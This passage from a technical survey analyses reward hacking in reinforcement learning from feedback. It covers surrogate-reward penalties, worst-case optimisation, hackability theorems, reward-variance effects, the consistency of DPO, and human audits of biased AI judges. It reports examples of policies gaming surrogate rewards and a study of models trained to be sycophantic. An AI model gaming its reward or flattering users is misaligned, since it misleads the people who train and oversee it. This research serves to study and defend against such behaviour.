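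- In traffic control, the surrogate was average speed and the true reward was based on commute time. Without a penalty, a car learned to stop on the on-ramp forever, which kept the motorway fast and trapped everyone behind it.
- In pandemic control, the surrogate left out the political cost of restrictions.
- In glucose control, it emphasised the cost of insulin over the patient's health.
- In a small grid world, a robot that should water tomatoes could stand in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appeared to be watered.
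- For the chatbot, a reward model with 70 million parameters was the surrogate, and one with 8 billion stood in for human judgement.

The table shows median true reward over five runs, with the best penalty weight for each method. Higher is better.

| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on actions | χ² on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
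| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | same as on actions | not run |

Policies trained without a penalty did worse than the reference policy in every task. Policies trained with the occupancy penalty beat the reference policy in all four simulations, while penalties on actions barely helped in the pandemic task and failed in the glucose task. In the pandemic task, a KL penalty on the states visited did better than the chi-squared penalty, reaching −10.24.

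The last column lets us estimate the gap. Training with the χ² occupancy penalty achieved about 84% of the improvement from training on the true reward in traffic and 86% in glucose, but only 11% in the pandemic task. All three policies improved on the reference, so none counts as reward hacking, but the pandemic policy fell far short of the one trained on the true reward. The tomato result also shows that training on the true reward doesn't always find the best policy.

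For the chatbot, χ² beat the reference policy at five of the nine penalty weights tested, while KL beat it at two. When an AI judge compared the trained policies with the reference, the median win rates were close, at 52.8% for χ² and 51.5% for KL. But the worst of the five KL runs won only 11.9% of comparisons, while the worst χ² run won 52.0%. The chatbot has no true-reward figure because the larger reward model could be hacked too.

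The penalty weights in these results were chosen using the true reward, which a developer with only a surrogate could not do. In each simulation, the best χ² occupancy penalty had a weight of 0.2σ̂, which is the weight the theorem gives for a correlation of 0.98. At lower correlations, the theorem gives a larger weight than the one that worked best.

### Optimising for the worst compatible score

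Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst true reward that has the assumed correlation with the surrogate. If s is the rise in surrogate score in standard deviations, the worst-case improvement is

σ*·( ρ·s − √(1 − ρ²)·√(χ² − s²) )

The formula follows from splitting the human score into its straight-line prediction from the surrogate and a remainder. The prediction contributes ρ·s. The remainder is uncorrelated with the surrogate, so it can lower the human score only through the part of the policy's movement that doesn't follow the surrogate scores, which is χ² − s².

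This guarantee is the exact worst case, so it is never weaker than the earlier theorem's. For the policy that always answers B, it raises the guarantee from 0.41 to 0.52 standard deviations. In the example, only two sets of scores have both the right correlation and the same mean and standard deviation as the human scores. One is the real set, and the other gives A 0.44, B 0.63 and C 1.82. The policy with the highest worst-case score across these two sets answers B 96.1% of the time and C 3.9% of the time, and it scores 0.673 under both.

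Liu and colleagues compared this max–min method with ORPO. The table gives worst-case figures in standard deviations under the reference policy, and a figure below zero means the policy could be worse than the reference.

| Task | Reference, true | ORPO, true | Max–min, true | ORPO, worst case | Max–min, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.01 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
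| Glucose (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Chatbot | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

Max–min has the better worst case in every task, but ORPO has the higher true reward in three of the five. Part of the worst-case gap arises because ORPO's second network had too little training to detect behaviour that the reference policy rarely shows. With longer training, ORPO's worst case on the tomato task improved to −1.1, better than max–min's, although that figure excludes states and actions the reference policy never visited.

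Every worst-case figure is below zero, so neither method guaranteed any improvement over the reference policy, even where the true reward improved a lot. The figures also depend on the correlation assumed in training, which Liu and colleagues chose by trying several values.

A second version of their method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of the surrogate's features, with no negative weights. Under this assumption, the worst case rises to +0.20 in traffic and +0.65 in the pandemic task. But when the true reward can use features that the surrogate lacks, such as political cost, the worst case for the same policies falls to −0.12 and −0.17.

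### An angle that says when to stop

Karwowski and colleagues take a geometric approach in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). A policy's total reward is the sum of the rewards for each state and action, weighted by the policy's occupancy. Each policy can therefore be represented as a point and each reward function as a direction, and training moves the point.

Suppose the directions of the surrogate and true rewards differ by an angle θ. A training step at an angle φ from the surrogate's direction is at most θ + φ from the true reward's direction, and the true reward can't fall while that sum is below 90°. At first, training can move straight along the surrogate's direction, but it has to turn away from it on reaching a limit, such as a probability of zero. A developer who knows θ can therefore stop when φ reaches 90° − θ.

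In the experiments, this rule always prevented the true reward from falling during training. However, stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. The loss was smaller when θ was small.

The angle gives every state and action equal weight. In the running example, C therefore counts as much as A or B, the angle is 125°, and the rule allows no training. Weighting the responses by their reference probabilities makes the cosine of the angle equal to the correlation, so θ drops to 37°. Training can then continue until A's probability reaches zero, with B at 96.1% and C at 3.9%. The only step left would move probability from B to C, at an angle of 79°, which exceeds the 53° limit. Training therefore stops at the same policy as under the max–min method.

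### What if the surrogate stops tracking the goal entirely?

One objection to these results is that Goodhart's law is mainly about generalisation, not approximation. In a well-known story, British officials in India paid for dead snakes, so people began to farm snakes. In another, Soviet factories were rewarded for the number of nails they made, so they produced tiny, useless ones. In both stories, once the reward changed people's behaviour, the measure no longer approximated the goal at all.

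With equal weights, a small angle means that the surrogate and human rewards agree across most states and actions. Real surrogates often look good only on the behaviour people have seen, which is a serious problem for the angle bound.

Correlation bounds handle the snake bounty better, because they allow the surrogate to be wrong by any amount about behaviour the reference policy never shows. Suppose one dead snake in 10,000 came from a farm before the bounty. A population that only farms snakes then has a χ² divergence of 9,999 from the earlier behaviour, and at a correlation of 0.8 the surrogate would have to rise by 60 standard deviations before the theorem guaranteed anything. If nobody farmed snakes before the bounty, the theorem doesn't cover farming.

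But the bound does this by discouraging all unfamiliar behaviour. A useful new way to catch snakes would get the same penalty as farming them. A developer can therefore use the correlation to work out how far the policy can move before the surrogate's accuracy in new situations starts to matter, but not whether the surrogate will be accurate in them.

The developer must also estimate the correlation from data that may not include the failure. If the sample does not include C, the estimated correlation is 1 and the recommended penalty is zero, so training produces a policy that always answers C.

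## What does agreement on rankings guarantee?

If the surrogate ranks all the responses to a prompt in the same order as people do, its top-scoring response is also the one people rate highest. A policy that can always give that response therefore has a gap of zero, even if the surrogate's scores are far from human scores. Best-of-N also has a gap of zero, because the surrogate picks the same response from each batch as people would. But a nearly perfect ranking guarantees very little. In the three-response example, the surrogate orders about 96% of pairs correctly, yet its top-scoring response has a human score of 0.

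With a KL penalty, a surrogate that ranks responses perfectly can still leave a gap between the two policies, because scaling the surrogate down preserves the ranking but has the same effect as strengthening the penalty. For example, at λ = 0.1, a surrogate equal to one hundredth of the human score leaves a gap of 0.14.

### A perfect ranking of responses can misrank policies

Suppose people score three responses at 0, 0.6 and 1, and the surrogate score is the cube of the human score, which gives 0, 0.216 and 1. A policy that always gives the middle response has a human score of 0.6 and a surrogate score of 0.216. A policy that gives the best response half the time and the worst response the other half averages 0.5 on both scores. The first policy is better by human judgement, but the second has the higher surrogate score.

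A free policy would always give the best response, but a real model may not be able to. Suppose a model gets two kinds of question equally often and can't tell them apart. A bold answer gets a human score of 1 on one kind and 0 on the other, while a cautious answer gets 0.6 on both. The surrogate ranks the two answers correctly for each question, but training on it makes the model give the bold answer, which lowers its average human score from 0.6 to 0.5.

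The gap can be much larger. A bold answer that works only 22% of the time has a higher surrogate score than the cautious one (0.22 against 0.216), and choosing it leaves a gap of 0.38. If the surrogate is a high enough power of the human score, the gap can come arbitrarily close to 1.

### When can two rewards never disagree about an improvement?

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls two rewards hackable if some change of policy raises one and lowers the other, and unhackable otherwise. Over all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random), two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same value.

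This is so restrictive because a policy's score is a weighted average of the scores of its responses. If a policy gives the 0.6 response at least 10% of the time, moving 10 percentage points of probability from that response equally to the other two lowers the human score by 0.01 but raises the surrogate score by 0.028. To rule out every such disagreement for a single prompt, the surrogate score must equal the human score times a positive constant, plus another constant. The surrogate must therefore preserve the relative sizes of the differences between responses as well as their order.

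*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates the theorem with its exact condition, that the set of policies contains an open set. Roughly, the set must include some policy along with every small variation in its behaviour. Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem still applies to the set of policies with a high surrogate score, since small changes are still possible within it.

With a finite set of policies, useful unhackable surrogates exist. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that decides which of three rooms to clean, where each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A surrogate that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because no choice of rooms has a higher surrogate score and a lower true score than another. If the surrogate rewards only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning just the attic has a higher surrogate score than cleaning the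 other two rooms but a true score of 1 instead of 2.

The first surrogate is no longer safe if the robot can randomise. Cleaning the attic and the kitchen earns 1 under the surrogate reward and 2 under the owner's. Cleaning the attic and the bedroom 60% of the time, and nothing the rest of the time, earns an average of 1.2 under both, so the surrogate favours the policy that is worse for the owner.

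Whether a pair is hackable doesn't determine the gap. The cubed score is hackable, but a free policy trained on it has a gap of zero. The surrogate that leaves out the kitchen is unhackable for a robot that doesn't randomise, but the robot can earn the maximum surrogate score without cleaning the kitchen, which leaves a gap of 1. A constant surrogate is unhackable with any reward, but a policy can't learn anything from it. Skalse and colleagues describe their definition as conservative because a pair is hackable if any harmful change exists, whether or not training would make that change.

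### High accuracy with the worst possible result

The 96% figure comes from drawing two responses from the reference policy and ignoring draws where both are the same. The surrogate correctly orders pairs of A and B, which make up 96.1% of the remaining draws, but misorders every pair that includes C. Since C is rare, these errors hardly affect accuracy, but they determine which response ranks first.

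The problem gets worse as the number of possible responses grows. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 equally likely responses, and the surrogate ranks them perfectly except that it moves the worst one to the top. Then 999 of the 499,500 pairs are in the wrong order, so accuracy is 99.8%, but a policy that always chooses the top-scoring response chooses the worst one.

A surrogate can also have low accuracy and no gap. If it puts the best response on top and the other 999 in reverse order, its accuracy is 0.2% and its gap is zero. Without further assumptions, pairwise accuracy therefore gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on the gap. Sriraman and Block's result showed that accuracy does help to bound how often best-of-N wins comparisons, provided N is small compared with one divided by the error rate.

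### Even flawless comparisons have a limit

A reward model learns its ranking from a limited number of comparisons, which also limits how much it can improve a policy. Aouad and colleagues study this with a simple model in which human scores for different responses are drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For each prompt, a random share p of all responses is suitable.

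M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit a given prompt. The policy has no information about the rest, so it can do no better than choose the best of those 2pM. If K is the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy, its improvement in human score is at most

σ·√(2·min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

This holds even if every comparison is correct. Increasing pM from 1,000 to 1 million raises the limit set by the data only from 3.9σ to 5.4σ. Aouad and colleagues also construct sets of comparisons that achieve a constant fraction of the limit, whether or not the labels are noisy. They conclude that K should be about log(pM), because a smaller value wastes data and a larger one risks optimising for errors.

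The logarithm depends on the assumption that scores are independent, so that a comparison gives no information about responses outside it. Real reward models generalise between responses, which could let them learn more from each comparison but also lets them make the same mistake on many responses.

### Accurate surrogates can make training slow

Most of the bounds so far concern the end point of optimisation, where the policy has the highest possible surrogate score or is the exact solution for its KL penalty. Training changes the policy gradually and usually stops before that point.

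In the simplest model of that path, each response has an adjustable number called a logit, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of its logit. Policy gradient methods, the family that includes PPO and GRPO, change the logit of a response y at the rate

π(y)·(r̂(y) − Ĵ(π))

if they have exact gradients and no KL penalty. Responses that score above the policy's current average become more attractive, and likely responses change fastest. If all the likely responses have nearly the same score, every bracket is close to zero and training hardly moves.

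Suppose a surrogate in the running example scores A at 0.400, B at 0.401 and C at 0. It ranks all three correctly, and the policy with the highest surrogate score always gives B. But at the start of training, B's logit rises relative to A's more than 300 times more slowly than it would with human scores. Rescaling the surrogate to match the range of the human scores barely helps, because nearly all of the surrogate's range lies between C and the other two.

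*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version. The bound depends on the reward variance, which is the variance of the surrogate score over the initial policy's responses to a prompt. If v is the average reward variance over the training prompts, the time needed to raise any reward by a fixed amount is at least on the order of v^(−1/3). Cutting v by a factor of 1,000 thus makes this lower bound ten times larger. Earlier work had shown that low variance makes the gradient small, and the new part of the proof shows that the gradient can't grow quickly either.

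A surrogate's accuracy does not determine its variance. For any initial policy, Razin and colleagues construct a perfectly accurate surrogate that takes arbitrarily long to produce a given improvement. They also construct a surrogate that gets almost every pair wrong but scores some sufficiently good response far above all others. This surrogate produces the same improvement in a time proportional to 1/p, where p is the initial probability of that response. Another theorem shows that the better of two surrogates can depend on the initial policy, since a surrogate may give clearly different scores to one model's likely responses but similar scores to another's.

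None of this affects best-of-N, which uses no gradients. Razin and colleagues confirm that a perfectly accurate surrogate is always optimal there.

### The experiments on reward variance

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model. They used ArmoRM, a strong reward model, as a substitute for human judgement and to label the comparisons. They trained five surrogate reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from UltraFeedback, a public dataset, and made a sixth by squeezing ArmoRM's scores together while preserving their order. They put all the scores on the same scale.

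| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 100% own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

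The squeezed surrogate raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), one of the imperfect reward models did better than ArmoRM itself. This advantage was temporary, because with longer training the true reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect models and sometimes fell.

After one epoch, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These figures come from only a few reward models, including one built to combine perfect accuracy with low variance, so the negative correlation may not be typical. But the experiment shows that when training is short, a surrogate that ranks every pair correctly can increase true reward less than one that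 gets a third of pairs wrong.

### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Scores that rank responses wrongly can also speed up training. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) classify surrogate errors by how they affect the speed at which the true reward rises.

The beneficial kind is a low score for a mediocre response. Suppose people score the best response at 1, a mediocre one at 0.8 and the rest at −1, as in one of the paper's simulations. Suppose the initial policy gives the best response 1% of the time, the mediocre one 20% of the time and each of 79 bad ones 1% of the time. The average score is then −0.62. Under the formula above, the best response's logit rises at a rate of 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016 and the mediocre one's at 0.20 × 1.42 = 0.284. The mediocre response gains so much faster that the best response's probability initially falls.

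Once the policy gives the mediocre response nearly every time, training almost stops, because the average score is close to 0.8 and the best response is too rare to have much influence. If the surrogate scores the mediocre response at −1, the best response is the only one above average, and its probability rises from the start. This surrogate's ranking is worse because it doesn't separate the mediocre response from the bad ones. Yet after the same limited amount of training, the policy trained on it can have a higher human score than the one trained on human scores, which makes the gap negative.

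Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long when the best response is rare enough. If its initial probability is p, training on the true reward takes time at least on the order of p^(−14/13), compared with at most p^(−1) for the altered surrogate. These expressions differ by only a factor of about three when p is one in a million, so the guaranteed advantage grows slowly. The proof also assumes that raising one response's logit doesn't affect the others. If the best and mediocre responses share features, learning the mediocre one may help the policy reach the best one.

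Harmful errors include giving a bad response the highest surrogate score. They also include giving a bad response a middling score, if the initial policy produces that response more often than the best one. Such a response never becomes the optimum, but training can stall on it for a long time.

If a response's score is wrong but still below the policy's initial average, the response loses probability anyway, so the error usually does no harm unless people rate that response highest. A wrong score for a response that the initial policy rarely gives also has little effect, at least for a while.

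The second kind is consistent with the running example, where the rare response C causes the whole gap, because C takes over only after a long time. If the policy follows the logit formula with the surrogate scores, it moves to B first, because B starts out 49 times as likely as C. B makes up more than 95% of its responses from roughly time 50 to time 1,200, and C takes over after that. At time 100, the policies trained on human and surrogate scores both have a human score of about 0.69, so there is almost no gap, but at the end point the gap is 0.7.

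The theorem covers much less of this path. For C, its guarantee that the two policies stay within 10 percentage points of each other holds only until time 0.3, when neither has moved much. A developer also can't rely on rare responses staying harmless, because training a neural network to give one response may make similar ones more likely.

### Should partly correct answers earn partial credit?

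Shang and colleagues applied the idea to prompts with two extra instructions, such as starting the response with a verb. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, with GRPO under two reward schemes. One gave 0.5 for each instruction followed, and the other gave 1 for following both and 0 otherwise.

When the model initially followed one of the two instructions much more often than the other, it sometimes learned only the easier one with partial credit but learned both with the all-or-nothing reward. When it was about equally likely to follow either, both schemes tended to work. There were exceptions, including cases where the model learned both instructions with partial credit but not with the all-or-nothing reward. If a model almost never follows both instructions, an all-or-nothing reward gives it almost nothing to learn from.

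One version of pairwise accuracy ignores misranked pairs when every dispreferred response scores below the policy's average. In tests, it usually predicted the result of training better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with the increase in true reward stayed below 0.4.

### Does training on comparisons reduce ranking errors?

Everything above takes the surrogate's ranking as given. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), Mohri and Zhong ask whether the usual training methods produce a good ranking. This is a question of consistency in the statistical sense, where "surrogate" means a training loss used in place of the number of misordered pairs.

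One such method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. It treats λ·log(π/π_ref) as the policy's score for a response and adjusts the policy until these scores fit people's comparisons. If the preferred response scores u higher than the other, the loss for the pair is log(1 + exp(−βu)), where β is a positive constant. Reward models based on the Bradley–Terry formula use the same loss with β = 1.

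Mohri and Zhong prove that coming close to the lowest loss a class of models can achieve guarantees nothing about ranking error. They assume that for any positive number, however small, there are two different responses whose scores differ by less than that number under every model in the class. They argue that neural networks meet this condition because they are continuous functions, so nearly identical responses get nearly identical scores.

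Suppose the data consist of one pair of responses, people always prefer the second, and no model can separate the two scores by more than 0.01. With β = 1, the lowest possible loss is at least 0.688. A model that scores every response at 0 has a loss of 0.693, within 0.005 of the minimum. But under the paper's definition, a tie counts as a preference for the first response, so this model's ranking error is 100%.

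With this loss, each misordered pair contributes at least log 2, about 0.69, so an average loss near zero forces the ranking error near zero as well. This contradicts the abstract's claim that reducing the loss to zero can leave the ranking error arbitrarily high. The theorem makes a weaker claim, about the distance from the lowest achievable loss, which may itself be high. The practical damage from a misordering also depends on the pair. Misordering two near-synonyms that people rate almost equally lowers the human score only slightly, while misordering "take 5 mg" and "take 50 mg" could lower it a lot.

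Mohri and Zhong's remedy is a margin γ, the minimum lead that the preferred response should have. If every model in the class separates every pair by at least γ, the excess ranking error is at most the excess loss divided by βγ, ignoring terms for the limits of the class. If β and γ are both 1, an excess loss of 0.005 means at most 0.5% excess ranking error.

Ordinary neural networks can't meet that condition. If a model prefers one response for one prompt and the other response for another, its score difference must pass through zero as the prompt changes continuously. Mohri and Zhong put the margin into the loss instead, replacing u with u − γ, so a correctly ranked pair still incurs a substantial loss if its score difference is too small. The new bound has an extra term for how far the models fall short of the margin. This term vanishes if the models can rank every pair correctly and scale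 up their scores without limit. For the troublesome pair above, however, the term is close to 1, so the bound again guarantees almost nothing.

A large fixed margin also forces a model to score responses far apart even when they mean the same thing. Their method, SA-DPO, makes the margin proportional to how different the two responses are in meaning, and they report that its generated text wins 58.5% of head-to-head comparisons. They also show that plain DPO is consistent on a finite set of comparisons if people's preferences never conflict and the model can separate every pair and scale up its scores. But even a consistent loss reduces only the average ranking error over the pairs in the data, so it would not prevent the problem with C.

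### When can surrogate data replace most human labels?

A surrogate with a poor ranking can still be useful if the developer also has a small amount of human data. Zhu, De Souza and colleagues (2025), in *When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?*, give conditions under which training on plentiful surrogate comparisons first reduces the number of human comparisons needed afterwards. They use the example of an experienced doctor, whose judgement is the target, and a student doctor, who provides the surrogate data. The conditions concern the policies that would result from training on each doctor's preferences with a KL penalty:

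- The two policies group prompts in the same way. Whenever one policy gives two prompts the same distribution of responses, so does the other. Both doctors recognise that two patients have the same complaint, even if they prescribe different treatments.
- Every distribution of responses that the expert policy uses also appears somewhere in the surrogate policy. The student knows all the right treatments but may match them to the wrong patients.
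- A small number of coordinates, D, is enough to describe all these distributions, and small changes in the coordinates correspond to small changes in the distributions.
- If the surrogate policy treats two prompts similarly, the expert policy doesn't treat them very differently.

Under these conditions, the expert policy is the surrogate policy with a small correction between its encoder and decoder. The encoder reduces each prompt to a few numbers, and the decoder turns those numbers into responses. The developer first trains both parts on surrogate comparisons, then freezes them and uses human comparisons to train only an adapter between them. In the example, the adapter learns which of the student's treatments the experienced doctor would give to each group of patients.

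The surrogate data saves human comparisons because it leaves less to learn from them. Zhu and colleagues bound the number of human comparisons sufficient for an error of at most ε. With the surrogate data, this bound grows roughly as (1/ε)^D, ignoring other factors. Without the surrogate data, the exponent is the dimension of a general-purpose representation of prompts, which may be far larger than D. At ε = 0.1, each extra dimension multiplies the bound by at least ten.

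These numbers are too large to guide how many labels to buy. Even with D = 5 and favourable constants, the bound exceeds 10¹⁶ comparisons. Both bounds give a sufficient number of labels, not the minimum, so comparing them doesn't prove that learning without the surrogate needs more labels. The analysis also assumes that the first stage has found the encoder and decoder exactly.

The conditions don't require surrogate scores to be close to human ones, or even to rank responses well. A student who gives every group of patients the wrong treatment can satisfy all four. But a developer can't fully check the conditions without knowing the expert policy, and Zhu and colleagues don't expect crowd workers without medical training to meet them. The running example fails the second condition because it has only one prompt, in which case the condition would require the human-trained and surrogate-trained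 policies to be identical.

Some human data is always necessary, because a developer with only surrogate comparisons can at best learn the surrogate's optimal policy, however many comparisons there are.

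## Can human labels show how close an AI judge is?

Human labels can show how people rate the policy trained on an AI judge's scores. If scores run from 0 to 1, about 740 labels are enough to estimate that policy's human score to within 0.05. The gap between this policy and one trained on human judgement is harder to establish, because it also depends on how well the second policy would have done. A sample of the reference policy's responses can also easily miss the judge's worst errors.

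### More AI labels don't cancel a shared error

An AI judge's errors are often systematic. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) lists three biases from earlier research: judges favour longer answers, answers shown first, and answers from models similar to themselves. Averaging more of a judge's scores reduces random noise but not these biases, just as averaging surrogates that all overrated C did not reduce the gap.

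A developer can remove some of these biases by design. For example, showing the judge each pair in both orders cancels a preference for the first answer. A preference for length is harder to remove, because longer answers are sometimes better. Adding judges built on other language models may not help much, because their errors are often highly correlated (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026, *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*).

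### Agreement with itself is not agreement with people

Consistency training rewards a model for agreeing with itself, so it needs no human labels. Africa and Mani, at the UK AI Security Institute, tested seven such methods in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026). They fine-tuned open models to misbehave in one of four known ways, then measured whether consistency training reduced the misbehaviour, in about 600 runs.

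Reward hacking fell in 63% of runs. Emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehaviour caused by training on a narrow kind of bad data, fell in 72%. Sycophancy fell in only 25%. To test for sycophancy, Africa and Mani had a user propose a wrong answer to a maths problem, such as 8 for the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18, and checked whether the model confirmed it.

They think consistency training reinforces behaviour that is already stable. The sycophantic answers followed a rigid template of validation and praise, while the reward hacks varied a lot. Selection also mattered, since training on the answer the model was most confident in raised sycophancy by 4.2 percentage points, while training on a single answer per prompt, with no selection, barely changed it (−0.7 points).

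These models were misaligned on purpose, and the increase in sycophancy almost vanished in Llama models that had already been instruction-tuned. Still, the experiments show that a model can become more consistent while moving further from what people want.

### Auditing the trained policy

The direct way to find out how people rate π̂ is to show them its responses. Draw n responses from π̂, each to a new prompt, and have people score them. If each label is the human score itself, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the sample average is off by more than t to

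2·exp(−2nt²)

Setting this bound to 0.05 with a margin of t = 0.05 gives n = ln(40)/(2 × 0.05²), or about 740 labels. Halving the margin quadruples the number of labels needed, and a margin of 0.01 requires about 18,400.

This number doesn't depend on how many responses are possible, how biased the judge is or how far training has moved the policy. The sample comes from the policy in question, so the audit needs no assumption about coverage. However, the audit can miss small losses. In the running example at λ = 0.1, the surrogate-trained policy has a human score of 0.493 and the reference policy has 0.543. Two audits with margins of 0.05 would usually give overlapping intervals, so the developer couldn't tell that training had made the model worse.

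A developer can evaluate best-of-N for many values of N from one set of labels. In *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) start with one response from the reference policy and its true reward for each prompt. They weight each reward by how likely best-of-N is to give that response, relative to the reference policy. If no two responses have the same surrogate score and each response is rare, the weight is N·F^(N−1), where F is the share of reference responses that score lower. The developer can estimate F by drawing more, unlabeled responses.

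Repeated responses are common in the running example, so the weights follow a slightly longer formula. At N = 10 they are 0.002 for A, 1.84 for B and 9.56 for C, and the weighted average of the human scores is the correct 0.633. At N = 100, C's weight is 63, so a few labelled responses can dominate the estimate. Schweisthal and colleagues reduce this noise by predicting the reward with a model and using the labels to correct the model's errors.

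They then choose the N with the highest lower confidence limit on improvement over the reference policy. If no limit is above zero, they keep N = 1. With enough data, this rule protects against choosing an N that makes the model worse. The surrogate alone could not do this in their tests on school maths problems, where its score kept rising with N while accuracy peaked and then fell.

### Why an audit doesn't give the gap

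Suppose an audit puts the human score of best-of-10 at 0.63. The policy selected on human scores could have scored anywhere from 0.63 to 1, so the gap could be anything from 0 to 0.37. Auditing more of π̂'s responses would not narrow this range much. The surrogate and human scores can even agree perfectly on the audited responses when there is a gap, as in the earlier example, where the surrogate underrated B and the trained policy always gave A.

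For best-of-N, people can score all N responses in each batch. The highest human score in the batch is what selection on human scores would have achieved. The difference between that score and the human score of the response the judge selected, averaged over batches, is an unbiased estimate of the gap. A margin of 0.05 takes about 740 batches, which is roughly 7,400 labels for best-of-10 and 740,000 for best-of-1,000.

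When training uses a KL penalty, the exact formula for π* lets a developer estimate π*'s human score from responses that are sampled from the reference policy and labelled by people. But this estimate can miss rare good responses. Suppose people score one response at 1 and all the others at 0.5, and the reference policy produces the better response once in 1,000 draws. At λ = 0.05, that response makes up 96% of π*'s output, so π*'s human score is 0.98. A sample of 740 reference responses has a 48% chance of missing it, in which case the developer would estimate π*'s score at 0.5.

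Samples can miss bad responses in the same way. C is absent from 37% of samples of 100 draws, and it takes 299 draws to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

### Stopping an audit early

The calculation for 740 labels assumes that the developer fixes the number in advance. If they check after every label and stop when the result looks good, the 95% guarantee no longer holds, because each check is another chance to be wrong. Gao and colleagues instead build a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that have a 95% chance of all containing the true average, so the developer can stop at any time without losing the guarantee.

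AI judges score every response, and people score a random subset. If m is the human score predicted from the judges' output, Y is the actual human score and a is the probability that people check the response, the simplest version of the estimate uses

- m + (Y − m)/a if people check the response
- m if they don't

For example, suppose the prediction is 0.9, the human score is 0.5 and a is 0.2. The response counts as −1.1 with probability 0.2 and as 0.9 with probability 0.8, which averages to the correct 0.5. The average is correct for any prediction, so the method doesn't assume that the judges are unbiased. A poor prediction only makes the estimate noisier. To reduce the noise, Gao and colleagues check responses more often when the human score is harder to predict.

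The intervals come from a betting argument. For each possible value of the true average, a hypothetical gambler starts with 1 unit and bets against that value at odds that would be fair if it were correct. If the value is correct, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. The method discards every value for which the gambler reaches 20 units and keeps the rest as the interval.

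On data from Chatbot Arena, where people compare the answers of two models, the method needed about 870 human labels on average to produce an interval 0.10 wide. The best competing method needed about 1,100. A fixed plan of 740 labels gives an interval of the same width without any AI judge, so the option to stop early requires about 130 more labels on average. The guarantee assumes that responses keep coming from the same distribution. If further training changes the policy, the developer needs a new audit.

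### Correcting many AI labels with a few human ones

Human labels can also improve the training signal. Suppose a judge picks the longer response in 70% of 100,000 pairs. On 1,000 similar pairs that people have also labelled, the judge picks the longer response 71% of the time and people pick it 58% of the time. The judge's bias is then about 13 points. Subtracting it from 70% gives an estimate that people would pick the longer response in 57% of the large set.

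Xia and colleagues apply this subtraction to two training methods. The first, debiased direct preference optimisation (DDPO), corrects the DPO loss:

corrected loss = average loss on the AI labels − average of w × (loss with the AI label − loss with the human label)

The second average is over the pairs that have both labels. The weight w adjusts for differences between the policies that generated the responses in the two datasets.

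The correction is zero when the human and AI labels agree. When they disagree, the difference in loss equals the policy's score for the response people prefer minus its score for the other response. A flexible model can therefore lower the corrected loss without limit by widening this margin on the few pairs where the labels disagree. The theory avoids this by assuming bounded scores.

Under that and other assumptions, Xia and colleagues bound the gap by a constant times

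(1/(λε)) · [ √(v/N) + √(vν/n) + √ν·‖ŵ − w‖ ]

- N is the number of AI labels and n the number of human labels.
- v measures how complex the class of possible policies is.
- ν is the rate at which the judge's labels disagree with human labels.
- ‖ŵ − w‖ is the error in the estimated weights, which is zero if the developer knows how the responses were generated.
- ε is a lower limit on the weights and on the reference policy's probabilities.

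With ν = 0.1, the judge makes the second term as small as ten times as many human labels would without a judge. But ν can't be that low if human choices are as random as the Bradley–Terry formula implies. When human scores span 1 point, people pick the lower-scoring response at least 27% of the time, so even a perfect judge disagrees with at least 27% of the labels. The judge then reduces the second term by at most as much as having 3.7 times as many human labels would.

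The factor 1/(λε) is a bigger problem. In the running example ε is at most 0.01, so at λ = 0.1 the factor is at least 1,000. Even if v and the unstated constant are both 1, bringing the second term down to 0.1 takes about 27 million human labels. A language model's rarest responses have far lower probabilities, so the bound is too loose to be useful there.

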